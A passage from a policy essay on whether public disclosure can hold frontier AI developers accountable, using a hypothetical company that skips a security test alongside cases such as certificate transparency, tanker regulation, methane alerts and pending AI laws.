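These audiences don't all have to receive the same facts, and nobody outside Harrow needs a copy of the weights. Harrow could publish the date of its security test, the date its engineers first used the model, and a summary of what the model can do. It could give details of an unfixed weakness to the assessor and the government, then publish them after the repair.

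Deciding who should see the training method is harder, because it is both evidence and a trade secret. If the arguments are close, it makes sense to show it to a small group first and set a date to reconsider wider release, since Harrow can't undo publication. Someone other than Harrow should fix that date in advance, because Harrow would have a strong incentive to keep postponing it.

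## Finding someone who will act on the information

Suppose Harrow publishes the dates, and they show that its engineers started using the model three weeks before the security test finished. Thousands of people may read this and disapprove, but Harrow has a reason to change only if some of them control something it needs and will withhold it.

### How browser makers came to police website certificates

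When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a private company, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser checks the signature against a built-in list of trusted authorities, and the site proves that it holds the secret half of the key. Almost any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at an obscure one puts everybody at risk.

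That happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. An intruder created more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn the public. The Google certificate came to light only in late August, when an Iranian asked on a Google help forum about a warning Chrome had shown him when he tried to open Gmail. The warning appeared because Google, which makes Chrome, had given the browser an extra list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Hardly any other sites had that protection. Within days the main browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and by the end of September it was bankrupt.

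So browser makers could already ruin a careless authority, but they had no dependable way of finding one. Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to give them one:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to public logs, which several organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the copy, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the finished certificate.
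4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't carry enough of them. Chrome applied this rule to one premium type of certificate from 2015 and to all new ones from 2018.
5. Website owners, or services acting for them, search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Whoever runs a log can add entries but can't quietly change or delete one. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until a single fingerprint stands for the whole log. Altering any old entry would change that last fingerprint, so anyone who had kept a copy would notice. Proving that a certificate is in a log of N entries takes about log₂ N fingerprints, or 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. (A dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people, so the people who monitor logs also need to compare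 what they have seen.)

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate came from Thawte, an authority owned by the American security company Symantec, which said it had been testing. Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) wrote that Google found several more with only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Google gave its evidence to the other companies that keep lists of trusted authorities so that they could check it themselves. The browser maker Opera had its own stake because some of the certificates were for its domain, and it blocked them (Opera, *Misissued certificates*).

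Google made Symantec log all its certificates from then on. In January 2017 more unrequested certificates were discovered, and by March Google had proposed steps that Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (2017) called "very severe". Symantec said Google was exaggerating the problem. After months of public argument, Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual withdrawal of trust. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the decision as a consensus across browsers. Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old system had issued after 1 December 2017, then those from before June 2016, and finally, in late 2018, the rest. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that a site that hadn't replaced its certificate in time would stop working in Chrome. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to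 a competitor.

This comes close to enforcement without law. No court or regulator took part, and ordinary users didn't have to understand certificates or do anything about them. In the deterrence condition, the logs raised p. The chance of a response, r, was high because a browser maker can act alone, and the loss, L, was Symantec's whole certificate business. Browser makers also had good reason to act, since users blame an unsafe browser. An unrequested certificate is also an unusually clear violation, because a site's owner knows which certificates it requested.

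But the arrangement depends on a few private gatekeepers, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, which decide which authorities nearly all browsers trust. In the Symantec case, Google owned the affected domain, investigated the offence, ran some of the logs and led the punishment, and it had recently started a competing certificate authority. The evidence was public, so others could check that Google wasn't just hurting a competitor, but an authority treated unfairly would still have few places to appeal. Gatekeepers also find it harder to punish a large offender. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec, whose certificates protected a large part of the web, remained partly trusted for three years after the first discovery.

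### Why tanker owners obeyed one rule and ignored another

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to keep the ship stable, then pump the oily water into the sea. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil they could discharge. Rules that took effect in the 1980s also required equipment. Large new tankers had to have separate tanks for seawater, and many older ones could instead install a system for washing their cargo tanks with crude oil.

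Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares the two kinds of rule, and the comparison is a good one because both applied to the same industry and aimed to prevent the same pollution. Crews widely ignored the discharge limits. Even if an aircraft spotted an oil slick far out at sea, somebody had to link it to a ship and then, usually, persuade the country where the ship was registered to prosecute. By contrast, well over 90% of tankers had the required equipment by 1991. Owners didn't fit separate tanks for financial gain, since the tanks made a ship more expensive and left less room for cargo.

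Mitchell's explanation is that an owner could hardly put a tanker into service without the equipment. The shipyard knew whether the tanks were there. So did the classification society, a private body that certifies how a ship is built, and insurers relied on its certificate. Port inspectors could also check the ship and keep it in harbour without a trial, which immediately cost the owner money. The treaty gave ports that power, so enforcement depended on both information and law.

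These checks also came before any oil reached the sea. Similarly, a cloud company could refuse to run a new model for Harrow's engineers until an assessor has certified that the security test is finished. That would make the test hard to skip, though Harrow could still ignore a bad result.

### Methane alerts that few countries answer

The UN Environment Programme uses satellites to spot very large methane leaks, mostly at oil and gas sites. Its Methane Alert and Response System notifies the government or the operator, then checks whether the leak stops. Many repairs are cheap, and the leaking gas is worth money.

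By June 2026 the system had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, but UNEP (2026) put the worldwide response rate at only 13%. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* had reported a rise from 1% to 12% in the year to October 2025, so progress seems to have slowed. A response means somebody investigated the alert and sent information back, which may not lead to a repair.

Countries differ enormously in how often they answer alerts about methane leaks. According to National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*, the United States answered none of its 138 alerts over the past year, and Iran, Russia and China answered none of theirs. Brazil, Argentina and Mexico answered all of them. But Mexico hadn't completed a repair, and the largest leak of the previous six months, an estimated 37 tonnes an hour, was in its waters.

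By November, operators had fixed 46 sources and 13 countries were answering at least 80% of their alerts, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), which reproduces a UNEP statement. (UNEP had counted ten such countries in June and named four new ones in November, so either one fell below 80% or the counts don't match.) Dividing the 46 fixed sources by the 5,000 alerts would understate the system's success, because one leak can set off many alerts. A few repairs can also do a lot of good, as in Algeria, where one stopped a decades-long leak and had the same short-term benefit as taking half a million cars off the road.

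Still, governments respond poorly to the alerts, even though the monitoring is excellent. UNEP can't close a market or a port, so a government that ignores an alert usually loses nothing. Turkmenistan may be starting to have a stronger reason to act. It answered about a fifth of its 192 alerts and has stopped eight leaks since late 2024. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026) explains that the European Union is phasing in methane rules for imported gas, with a maximum methane intensity for gas under new contracts from August 2030. A researcher quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Data on super-polluting plumes show Turkmenistan’s joining of Global Methane Pledge* thinks the country clearly wants access to that market. But it sells most of its gas to China, and nobody has built the pipeline that could take large amounts to Europe. The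 European rules probably explain only part of the change so far, if any.

### When shaming a government works

Publicity is often the only sanction human rights groups have. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton tested how well it works, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded when the UN, Amnesty International and the Western news media criticised a government for abuses, then used statistical models to see how its conduct changed.

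Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for instance by holding elections. They rarely reduced killing, torture and other political violence, and some became more violent. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders can pass a reform but can't control their police or army. Others may allow an election and then terrorise the opposition to cancel out the reform. The results are correlations, and critics tend to pick governments whose conduct is already getting worse, so it's hard to know what would have happened without the criticism.

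Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect depends on who is doing the criticising. Part of her evidence comes from a UN process called the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations about one another's human rights records and the government under review states which ones it accepts. Governments criticise their rivals more harshly than their friends, but they are more likely to accept criticism from friends. A friend can threaten a relationship that the government values. Criticism from a rival is easy to present as an attack on the nation, and a leader may become more popular at home by defying it. Defiance is therefore most likely when the critic is an enemy, the government has little to lose from the relationship, and its own public resents outside interference. The critics with the most influence are often the least willing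 to speak. (Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise, and a government may accept one that it never carries out.)

Harrow is a company, not a government, but it could respond in similar ways. It might answer criticism with a longer safety report and keep skipping the test, or tell its staff that a jealous rival was behind the complaint. A quiet warning from its largest customer would be harder to dismiss.

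### Grading AI companies

Campaign groups can withhold very little from an AI company themselves, but they can sue, organise boycotts and put information in a form that other audiences can use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent attempt at the last of these. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company a grade in each of six areas, and the institute averaged the results.

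| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | — | F | 0.33 | No |

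These grades are easy to understand, but they combine very different things. Companies get credit under one indicator for answering the institute's survey, and under another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so the score partly measures a company's relationship with the institute. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a small gap, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, reflects a real difference or a couple of strict reviewers.

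The companies' public responses have had little substance. Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey but got no answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported that the December 2025 edition had judged the industry's practices "far short of emerging global standards". When Reuters asked xAI for comment on that edition, the company sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The index does seem to prompt companies to disclose some information, since five answered the survey in 2026, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*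 (Cumming, 2025) reported that five had also answered for the December edition.

There is little sign that the grades have changed how companies treat their most important promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the deadlines, rather than the grades, may have prompted the changes.

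### Customers and investors

Customers can take away revenue, and those that have done so publicly have often been protecting themselves. In 2023, for example, Samsung stopped its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after some employees uploaded confidential code. A large customer may even punish caution. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. People designing disclosure rules therefore shouldn't assume that the most powerful customers want the safest supplier.

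Investors can refuse new money, sell their shares or vote against management. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on how the company uses AI. That is a lot for a shareholder proposal, but the proposal failed, and it wasn't mainly about catastrophic risk. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders can rarely win. Investors briefly marked down companies named in the first American toxic-release figures because the releases looked like liabilities. An AI company's warning may instead make investors value it more, because a model that could help with cyberattacks is also likely to be good at programming that customers will pay for. After AI companies issued warnings in September 2026, Burke's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* discussed what those companies had to gain.

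### Insurers, cloud companies and chip makers

Insurers can refuse cover, which matters most if customers or lenders require developers to have it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. This suggests that some insurers will avoid AI risk, but a general exclusion applies to careful and careless developers alike. To reward testing, an insurer would have to charge Harrow less if it tested, which would require good data on losses and access to Harrow's records. Tanker insurers could rely on classification societies for that kind of access. A very rich developer might also choose to cover its own losses.

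Cloud companies and chip makers have the most direct power, because a developer can't train a large model without computing power. Publicity can influence them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No supplier is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over a skipped safety test, and the suppliers' interests make this unlikely. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so each would damage its own investment and lose a huge customer. Google had no such stake in Symantec. Google also makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on outside suppliers.

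### Staff and rival companies

Staff can withhold skills that are hard to replace, and they have used this power more effectively than any other private audience. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Future of Life Institute describes a similar retreat at other companies. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from those terms within days, which suggests that embarrassment in front of its own staff worked, though the change was also easy to make.

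In the biggest use of this power, employees backed a chief executive against his board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in five days. Employees often own shares whose value depends on the company's growth, so they may be less angry about a discovery that makes Harrow look reckless than about a board that tries to slow the company down.

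Rivals can expose Harrow's mistakes, hire its unhappy engineers or refuse to exercise restraint themselves. They have the expertise to find mistakes, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. But rivals may also make things worse, because some of the weakened pledges to pause now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all called for an option to pause, on the assumption that other well-resourced companies would stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. News that Harrow skipped its test could give every rival an excuse to skip one too. Unless an audience outside the industry punishes Harrow first, this is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

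### Voters

Voters can remove politicians from office, but they can't directly penalize Harrow. A credible threat may be enough to make politicians act. In 2018 campaigners collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a data privacy law on the California ballot, and legislators quickly passed their own version so that the campaigners would withdraw theirs. The threat worked because it concerned a single question. In an ordinary election, such as the 2026 midterms, a voter who is angry about AI has to weigh it against every other issue, and a politician who loses that person's vote may not learn why.

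## Deciding what the law must supply

Voters who get a politician's attention may end up with a law, and someone must then decide what it should require. If publicity alone could restrain developers, the law might only need to require disclosure, or might not be needed at all. In most cases we can't tell whether publicity alone is enough, because it tends to arrive together with legal penalties and either could have caused the change. Studies of Canadian pulp mills and of forest clearing in Brazil come closer than most to separating the two effects.

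### Naming polluters while prosecuting them

In July 1990 the environment ministry of British Columbia, Canada, started publishing a list of polluters twice a year while continuing to take offenders to court. *Incentives for Pollution Control* (Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante, 1999) uses this overlap to compare publicity with prosecution at the same plants over the same years.

They followed 15 pulp and paper plants from 1987 to 1996. For each plant and year, they recorded how often it appeared on the list, how many prosecutions it faced and how much it paid in fines. They also recorded when it came under the stricter standards the province adopted in December 1990. The old rules let some coastal plants release 30 kilograms of oxygen-depleting waste per tonne of product, and the new limit was 7.5. The maximum fine rose at the same time from C$50,000 to C$3 million. They then used a statistical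 model to estimate how pollution changed with each recorded factor, allowing for the others and for the plant's output, location and pollution the year before.

| | Oxygen-depleting waste (kg a day) | Suspended solids (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Average plant | 10,479 | 8,687 |
| Change with one listing for breaking a permit | −1,111 to −1,164 | −1,225 to −1,261 |
| Change under the new standards | −3,800 to −4,511 | −1,291 to −1,910 |

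A listing was therefore associated with a cut of roughly 11% to 14% of average emissions. The new standards cut oxygen-depleting waste by three to four times as much, and they applied every year, whereas a listing was a single event. The number of prosecutions made no measurable difference.

Foulon and colleagues conclude that the list probably had a stronger effect than fines did, but this depends on the size of the fine. They compare one listing with a doubling of the average fine, which was only about C$4,300 per plant per year because most plants paid nothing in most years. The 17 fines courts imposed averaged about C$34,000. By the study's estimates, a fine of that size cut oxygen-depleting waste the next year by about 10% of the permitted amount, compared with 6% for a listing. A listing also cut suspended solids by 9%, while fines had no measurable effect on them. The list may have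 mattered more mainly because the province used it more. The 15 plants were listed about 36 times for breaking permits, while 126 prosecutions led to only those 17 fines.

Until 1994 the list also had a section for plants that worried the ministry even though they complied with their permits or didn't need one. Appearing there had no consistent effect on pollution. This is the study's closest test of publicity without a violation, and it suggests that much of the other listings' effect came from the law. But the evidence is thin, because the 15 plants appeared in this section only about 12 times and companies complained that the ministry's criteria were subjective.

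Plants also tended to be listed after a few bad months, so their pollution might have fallen anyway. And the model estimates the effects of publicity and penalties separately, so it can't show whether a listing works better when a heavy fine might follow. Foulon and colleagues conclude that information "cannot necessarily replace traditional enforcement" and that the two may work best together.

### What happened when clouds hid the Amazon

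Since 2004, a Brazilian satellite system called DETER has compared pictures of the same place at different times and sent the location of any new gap in the forest to Ibama, the federal environmental police. Most of the clearing is illegal. The alerts need to be fast because officers can seize or destroy the tractors if they arrive while the work is going on, but may find only cleared land if they arrive later.

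Clearing fell by nearly 85% in less than a decade, but other policies and crop prices changed too. Comparing places doesn't help much either. Officers go where the clearing is, so a simple comparison makes enforcement look useless. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, got around this by using the weather:

1. DETER can't see through cloud, so it sends no alerts from an area while cloud covers it.
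2. Ibama's officers are then less likely to go there, and they issue fewer fines.
3. A separate annual survey, which uses sharper pictures from the dry season, later records how much forest people cleared.
4. If clearing rises after cloudy years, and the weather itself doesn't explain the rise, the officers' absence probably does.

They applied this to 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, controlling for rainfall, temperature, farm prices, lasting differences between municipalities and any cloud in the annual survey. A one-standard-deviation increase in cloud cover reduced the number of fines by nearly a quarter of the average. They estimate that 50% more enforcement reduces clearing the following year by about 25%. Their 2019 working paper, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, found no evidence that the clearing had moved to neighbouring areas.

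Clouds block the satellite's view and also keep officers away, so either effect could explain why people cleared more land. Clearing showed no clear rise in the cloudy year itself but rose the year after, once fewer officers had visited, which suggests that the drop in visits was responsible. But landowners may not have known when the satellite could see them, so the timing doesn't rule out some deterrence from observation alone.

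People cleared 69,500 square kilometres between 2007 and 2016. Assunção and colleagues also estimate that the total would have been 279,000 without DETER's alerts, if Ibama had kept to its earlier pattern of enforcement, and 338,000 with no enforcement at all. These estimates assume that an effect measured from modest differences in the number of fines would continue in a straight line down to zero fines, so they are much less reliable than the 25% figure. Still, they suggest that knowing where to send officers mattered a great deal.

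The study doesn't show whether fines and raids worked by frightening people or by taking away their tractors. If taking the tractors was what worked, publicity would be a poor substitute, because people who see a satellite map can't confiscate equipment. Brazil also didn't try sending out alerts without officers to follow them up. The methane alerts described earlier come close to that, and governments answered only 13% of them.

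### Whether treaties need penalties

Treaties might show information working without enforcement, since governments can't send police to arrest one another. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, a lawyer and a former American defence official, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, the cause is often unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or changes that take longer than expected. In their view, sanctions do little about these problems, and governments rarely agree to impose them. Regular reporting, discussion and practical help usually work better. Transparency also reassures each government that the others are complying, which in an assurance problem is enough for it to comply too.

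George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little, because governments tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose a country expects to cut its emissions by 9% for its own reasons and signs a treaty that requires 10%. It will probably comply, with or without penalties. If the treaty required 40%, the country would be much more tempted to cheat, and it would take a much larger penalty to prevent that. Downs and his colleagues called the gap between what a treaty requires and what governments would have done without it the depth of cooperation.

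The same point follows from the deterrence condition. Harrow skipped a test that would have cost it 100 because its expected loss from exposure was only 80. It would have run a test that cost 10. Harrow's record of keeping promises that cost little to keep is therefore weak evidence that it will keep an expensive one.

The tanker treaties partly support both sides. Owners were unlikely to fit expensive separate ballast tanks without the treaties, but they did so largely because ports and insurers could keep a ship without them out of service. The Montreal Protocol also required a lot of its members. It combined reporting and money for poorer countries with limits on trade with countries that stayed out, and China responded to the CFC-11 findings with factory inspections. Neither case shows transparency and help securing costly changes on their own.

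The argument by Downs and his colleagues also has a weakness, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty. A shallow treaty may also be a reasonable first step if members deepen it later. And penalties are no use against a country that can't measure its own emissions.

Frontier developers have plenty of money and skill, so the temptation to break a rule is probably a bigger problem for them than being unable to follow it. The exception is a rule that nobody knows how to satisfy. If no existing test can show whether a model is safe enough, fining Harrow for not running one won't produce such a test.

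### What the law can add

A law can strengthen information in several ways, and each fixes a different weakness.

- *A duty to report.* Harrow could otherwise publish its good results and say nothing about the test it skipped. With a duty and a deadline, a missing report is itself a violation, and outsiders can see it without knowing what the report would have contained.
- *Penalties for false statements.* If lying costs nothing unless customers care, Harrow may as well claim that it ran the test. A penalty also makes its honest reports more believable.
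- *Protection for people who speak.* An engineer who knows the true date needs to know whom she can tell, and that Harrow can't fire or sue her for telling them.
- *Access for auditors.* A legal right to see the records would free an assessor from depending on Harrow's goodwill.
- *Power to stop an activity.* An official who can suspend a model doesn't have to wait for customers to leave.

Reporting duties, penalties for lying, staff protection and audits all make outsiders more likely to learn the truth, but they don't guarantee that anybody will act on it. The power to stop an activity gives officials a way to act, and it is the only item on the list that can directly prevent an irreversible harm. It still depends on the others, because an official who doesn't know about Harrow's model can't suspend it.

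### AI laws at the end of 2026

The main measures for frontier AI supply some of these powers and leave out others.

| Measure | Status | Main reporting duties | Outside checking | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, serious incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | No compulsory audit | No emergency power |
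| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | No compulsory audit | No emergency power |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documents and a training-data summary; for the riskiest models, also serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
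| FRONTIER Act | Still a bill in mid-November 2026 | Model cards, risk frameworks, incidents | Independent audits | Emergency orders, including for internal use |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | None that a court can enforce | Companies promise an outside auditor | None |

Besides requiring documents, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can also face a penalty. So if Harrow's framework promised the security test, skipping the test would be illegal.

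But the maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, Harrow gained $100 million by skipping the test and expected to lose $80 million from exposure when outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out. A single maximum fine would raise the expected loss to $80.5 million. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to change Harrow's decision. The law might still have a larger effect if an official finding persuaded customers to leave.

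The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Harrow took in $5 billion a year, 3% would be $150 million. If EU law required the test, Harrow's expected loss would rise from 80 to 155, and it would run the test. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is likely to be smaller. But the EU rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and a model that only Harrow's own engineers use may not be covered.

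SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect what they tell journalists or private evaluators. This gap matters for embedded evaluators, because an engineer who told METR about a skipped test would have to look for protection elsewhere, perhaps in her company's contract with METR.

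The FRONTIER Act would fill several gaps. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in the House on 23 July with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers' duties would depend on their size, and the largest would need independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

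The bill is also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. That could override state measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so whether it strengthened the law overall would depend on which of their requirements survived. OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Downs and his colleagues would probably ask how much those audits would change OpenAI's behavior before treating its support as a concession.

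By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but it will lapse if it hasn't become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules, although a Republican president makes the outcome uncertain. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a narrower Senate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforce disclosure duties.

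The White House Accord has no such enforcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that left would face embarrassment but no penalty. The six competitors may have signed together because they all wanted more oversight, or because signing required little of them. The content of the audits should help show which, especially if an auditor finds something that a company would rather keep quiet.

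Ordinary law can sometimes give a voluntary promise a little force. A company that misleads the public about its safety practices may break consumer-protection law even if no statute required those practices. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state's suit relies partly on that idea. But consumer-protection law does little to stop a company from openly changing its promise.

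### When a company can rewrite its promise

In February 2026, Anthropic openly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will add safeguards as its models become more capable. Since 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards couldn't keep up. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It also promised regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

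That argument may be right, and Anthropic didn't hide the change. The old promise was public, so outsiders could compare the two versions and criticise the difference, but they couldn't hold Anthropic to the earlier one. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would be expensive, which is when the company has most reason to rewrite it. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic wasn't alone in weakening such a pledge.

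Better monitoring doesn't solve this and may even encourage companies to rewrite their promises. In the earlier example, it raised the expected cost of secretly skipping the test from 80 to 112, which was enough to deter Harrow. But if openly dropping its promise to run the test cost Harrow 30 in bad publicity, it would still gain 70 by dropping the promise and then skipping the test legally.

SB 53 allows this. It penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A published change is better than a secret breach because the public learns what happened, but the law doesn't make Harrow run the test.

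A company can make a promise harder to rewrite without making it permanent. Harrow could agree that any weakening of the promise takes effect only six months after it is published, and never for a model already in training. It could write the test into its contracts with customers, who would then have to consent to a change or could sue over it. Or a legislature could set minimum requirements that companies may add to but not remove. Each of these options would let Harrow correct a mistake but stop it from abandoning a safeguard as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

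There is also a good case for letting companies revise their promises. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes company commitments as early versions of a product, which developers should release quickly and keep improving. He suggests that critics pay less attention to the commitments' lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon after the article appeared. His approach makes more sense for technical details, such as which test to use, than for a promise to stop, because a company learns little about AI risk from discovering that its rivals are catching up.

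### Half measures and premature rules

Critics of transparency worry that legislators will settle for it. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that "transparency does not produce accountability on its own" and that audits and assessments can turn into box-ticking. They draw on decades of privacy law, in which companies met procedural requirements but kept collecting people's data. They accept that disclosure is useful but think it can be dangerous when it makes people believe the problem is under control. They want legislators to impose duties of care and loyalty, regulate how companies design AI systems, ban the most dangerous uses and let injured people sue.

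The evidence from British Columbia and Brazil supports much of this. But Hartzog and colleagues go further, saying that accountability practices can't have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk. Browser makers ended Symantec's certificate business without either. That case was unusual because the violations were clear and a few companies could shut the offender out. Both conditions are still mostly missing in frontier AI.

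People who prefer transparency for now often worry that legislators will write the wrong rules. Karnofsky points out that nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can measure a medicine's effects on patients. The risks of AI are broader and less well understood, and some concern systems that don't exist yet. Rules written too early could hold back useful work without making anyone safer. But he also thinks the science could take decades to mature, and he doesn't want policymakers to treat detailed regulation and doing nothing as their only options. Regulators also have more to study than they did in 2024, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

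*Who Can Say No?* proposes starting with publication, which one company can do alone, then adding contracts that let an outsider stop a project, and then laws. It reviews fifty older mechanisms, from referees to stock-market trading halts, and finds that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted. This makes a modest start seem worthwhile. But the fifty are mostly mechanisms that survived, so they don't show how many voluntary efforts ended before anyone made them binding.

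Legislators can avoid some premature rules by starting with duties about facts. They can require Harrow to report when it ran a security test, punish it for lying about the date, protect the engineer who corrects it and give an auditor the records, all without knowing which test is best. These duties would still be useful if the test changed next year, while a statute that named a particular test might not be. If legislators do want to name one, they could give the rule an expiry date or let a regulator update it.

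The power to stop a model is harder to postpone, because disclosure after an irreversible accident is too late. It would also do the most damage if an official misjudged the evidence or used the power against a political enemy. A short time limit and quick court review would reduce that danger. Somebody should also test the procedure under independent observation before an emergency, as *Who Can Say No?* recommends for any power to stop AI systems. Otherwise the Secretary of Commerce might order Harrow to suspend a model and find that nobody there knows how to shut down every copy.

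## Judging whether disclosure caused the change

Suppose a disclosure law takes effect in January, and by June Harrow is finishing every security test before its engineers use the model. The law may have caused the change, but Harrow may also have bought faster testing software in March, lost a contract over a late test, or just got better at filling in the dates. These explanations are much easier to tell apart if somebody plans the evaluation before the law takes effect.

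### What an evaluator should check

The evaluator needs a baseline, meaning a record of what Harrow did before it had to disclose anything. A single earlier figure isn't enough, because Harrow may already have been improving. If it ran 50% of its tests on time in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 70% in 2026, a law that took effect at the start of 2026 may have changed nothing.

A comparison group helps with changes that affect the whole industry, such as better testing software. The usual calculation is

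effect = change among developers that must disclose − change among developers that needn't

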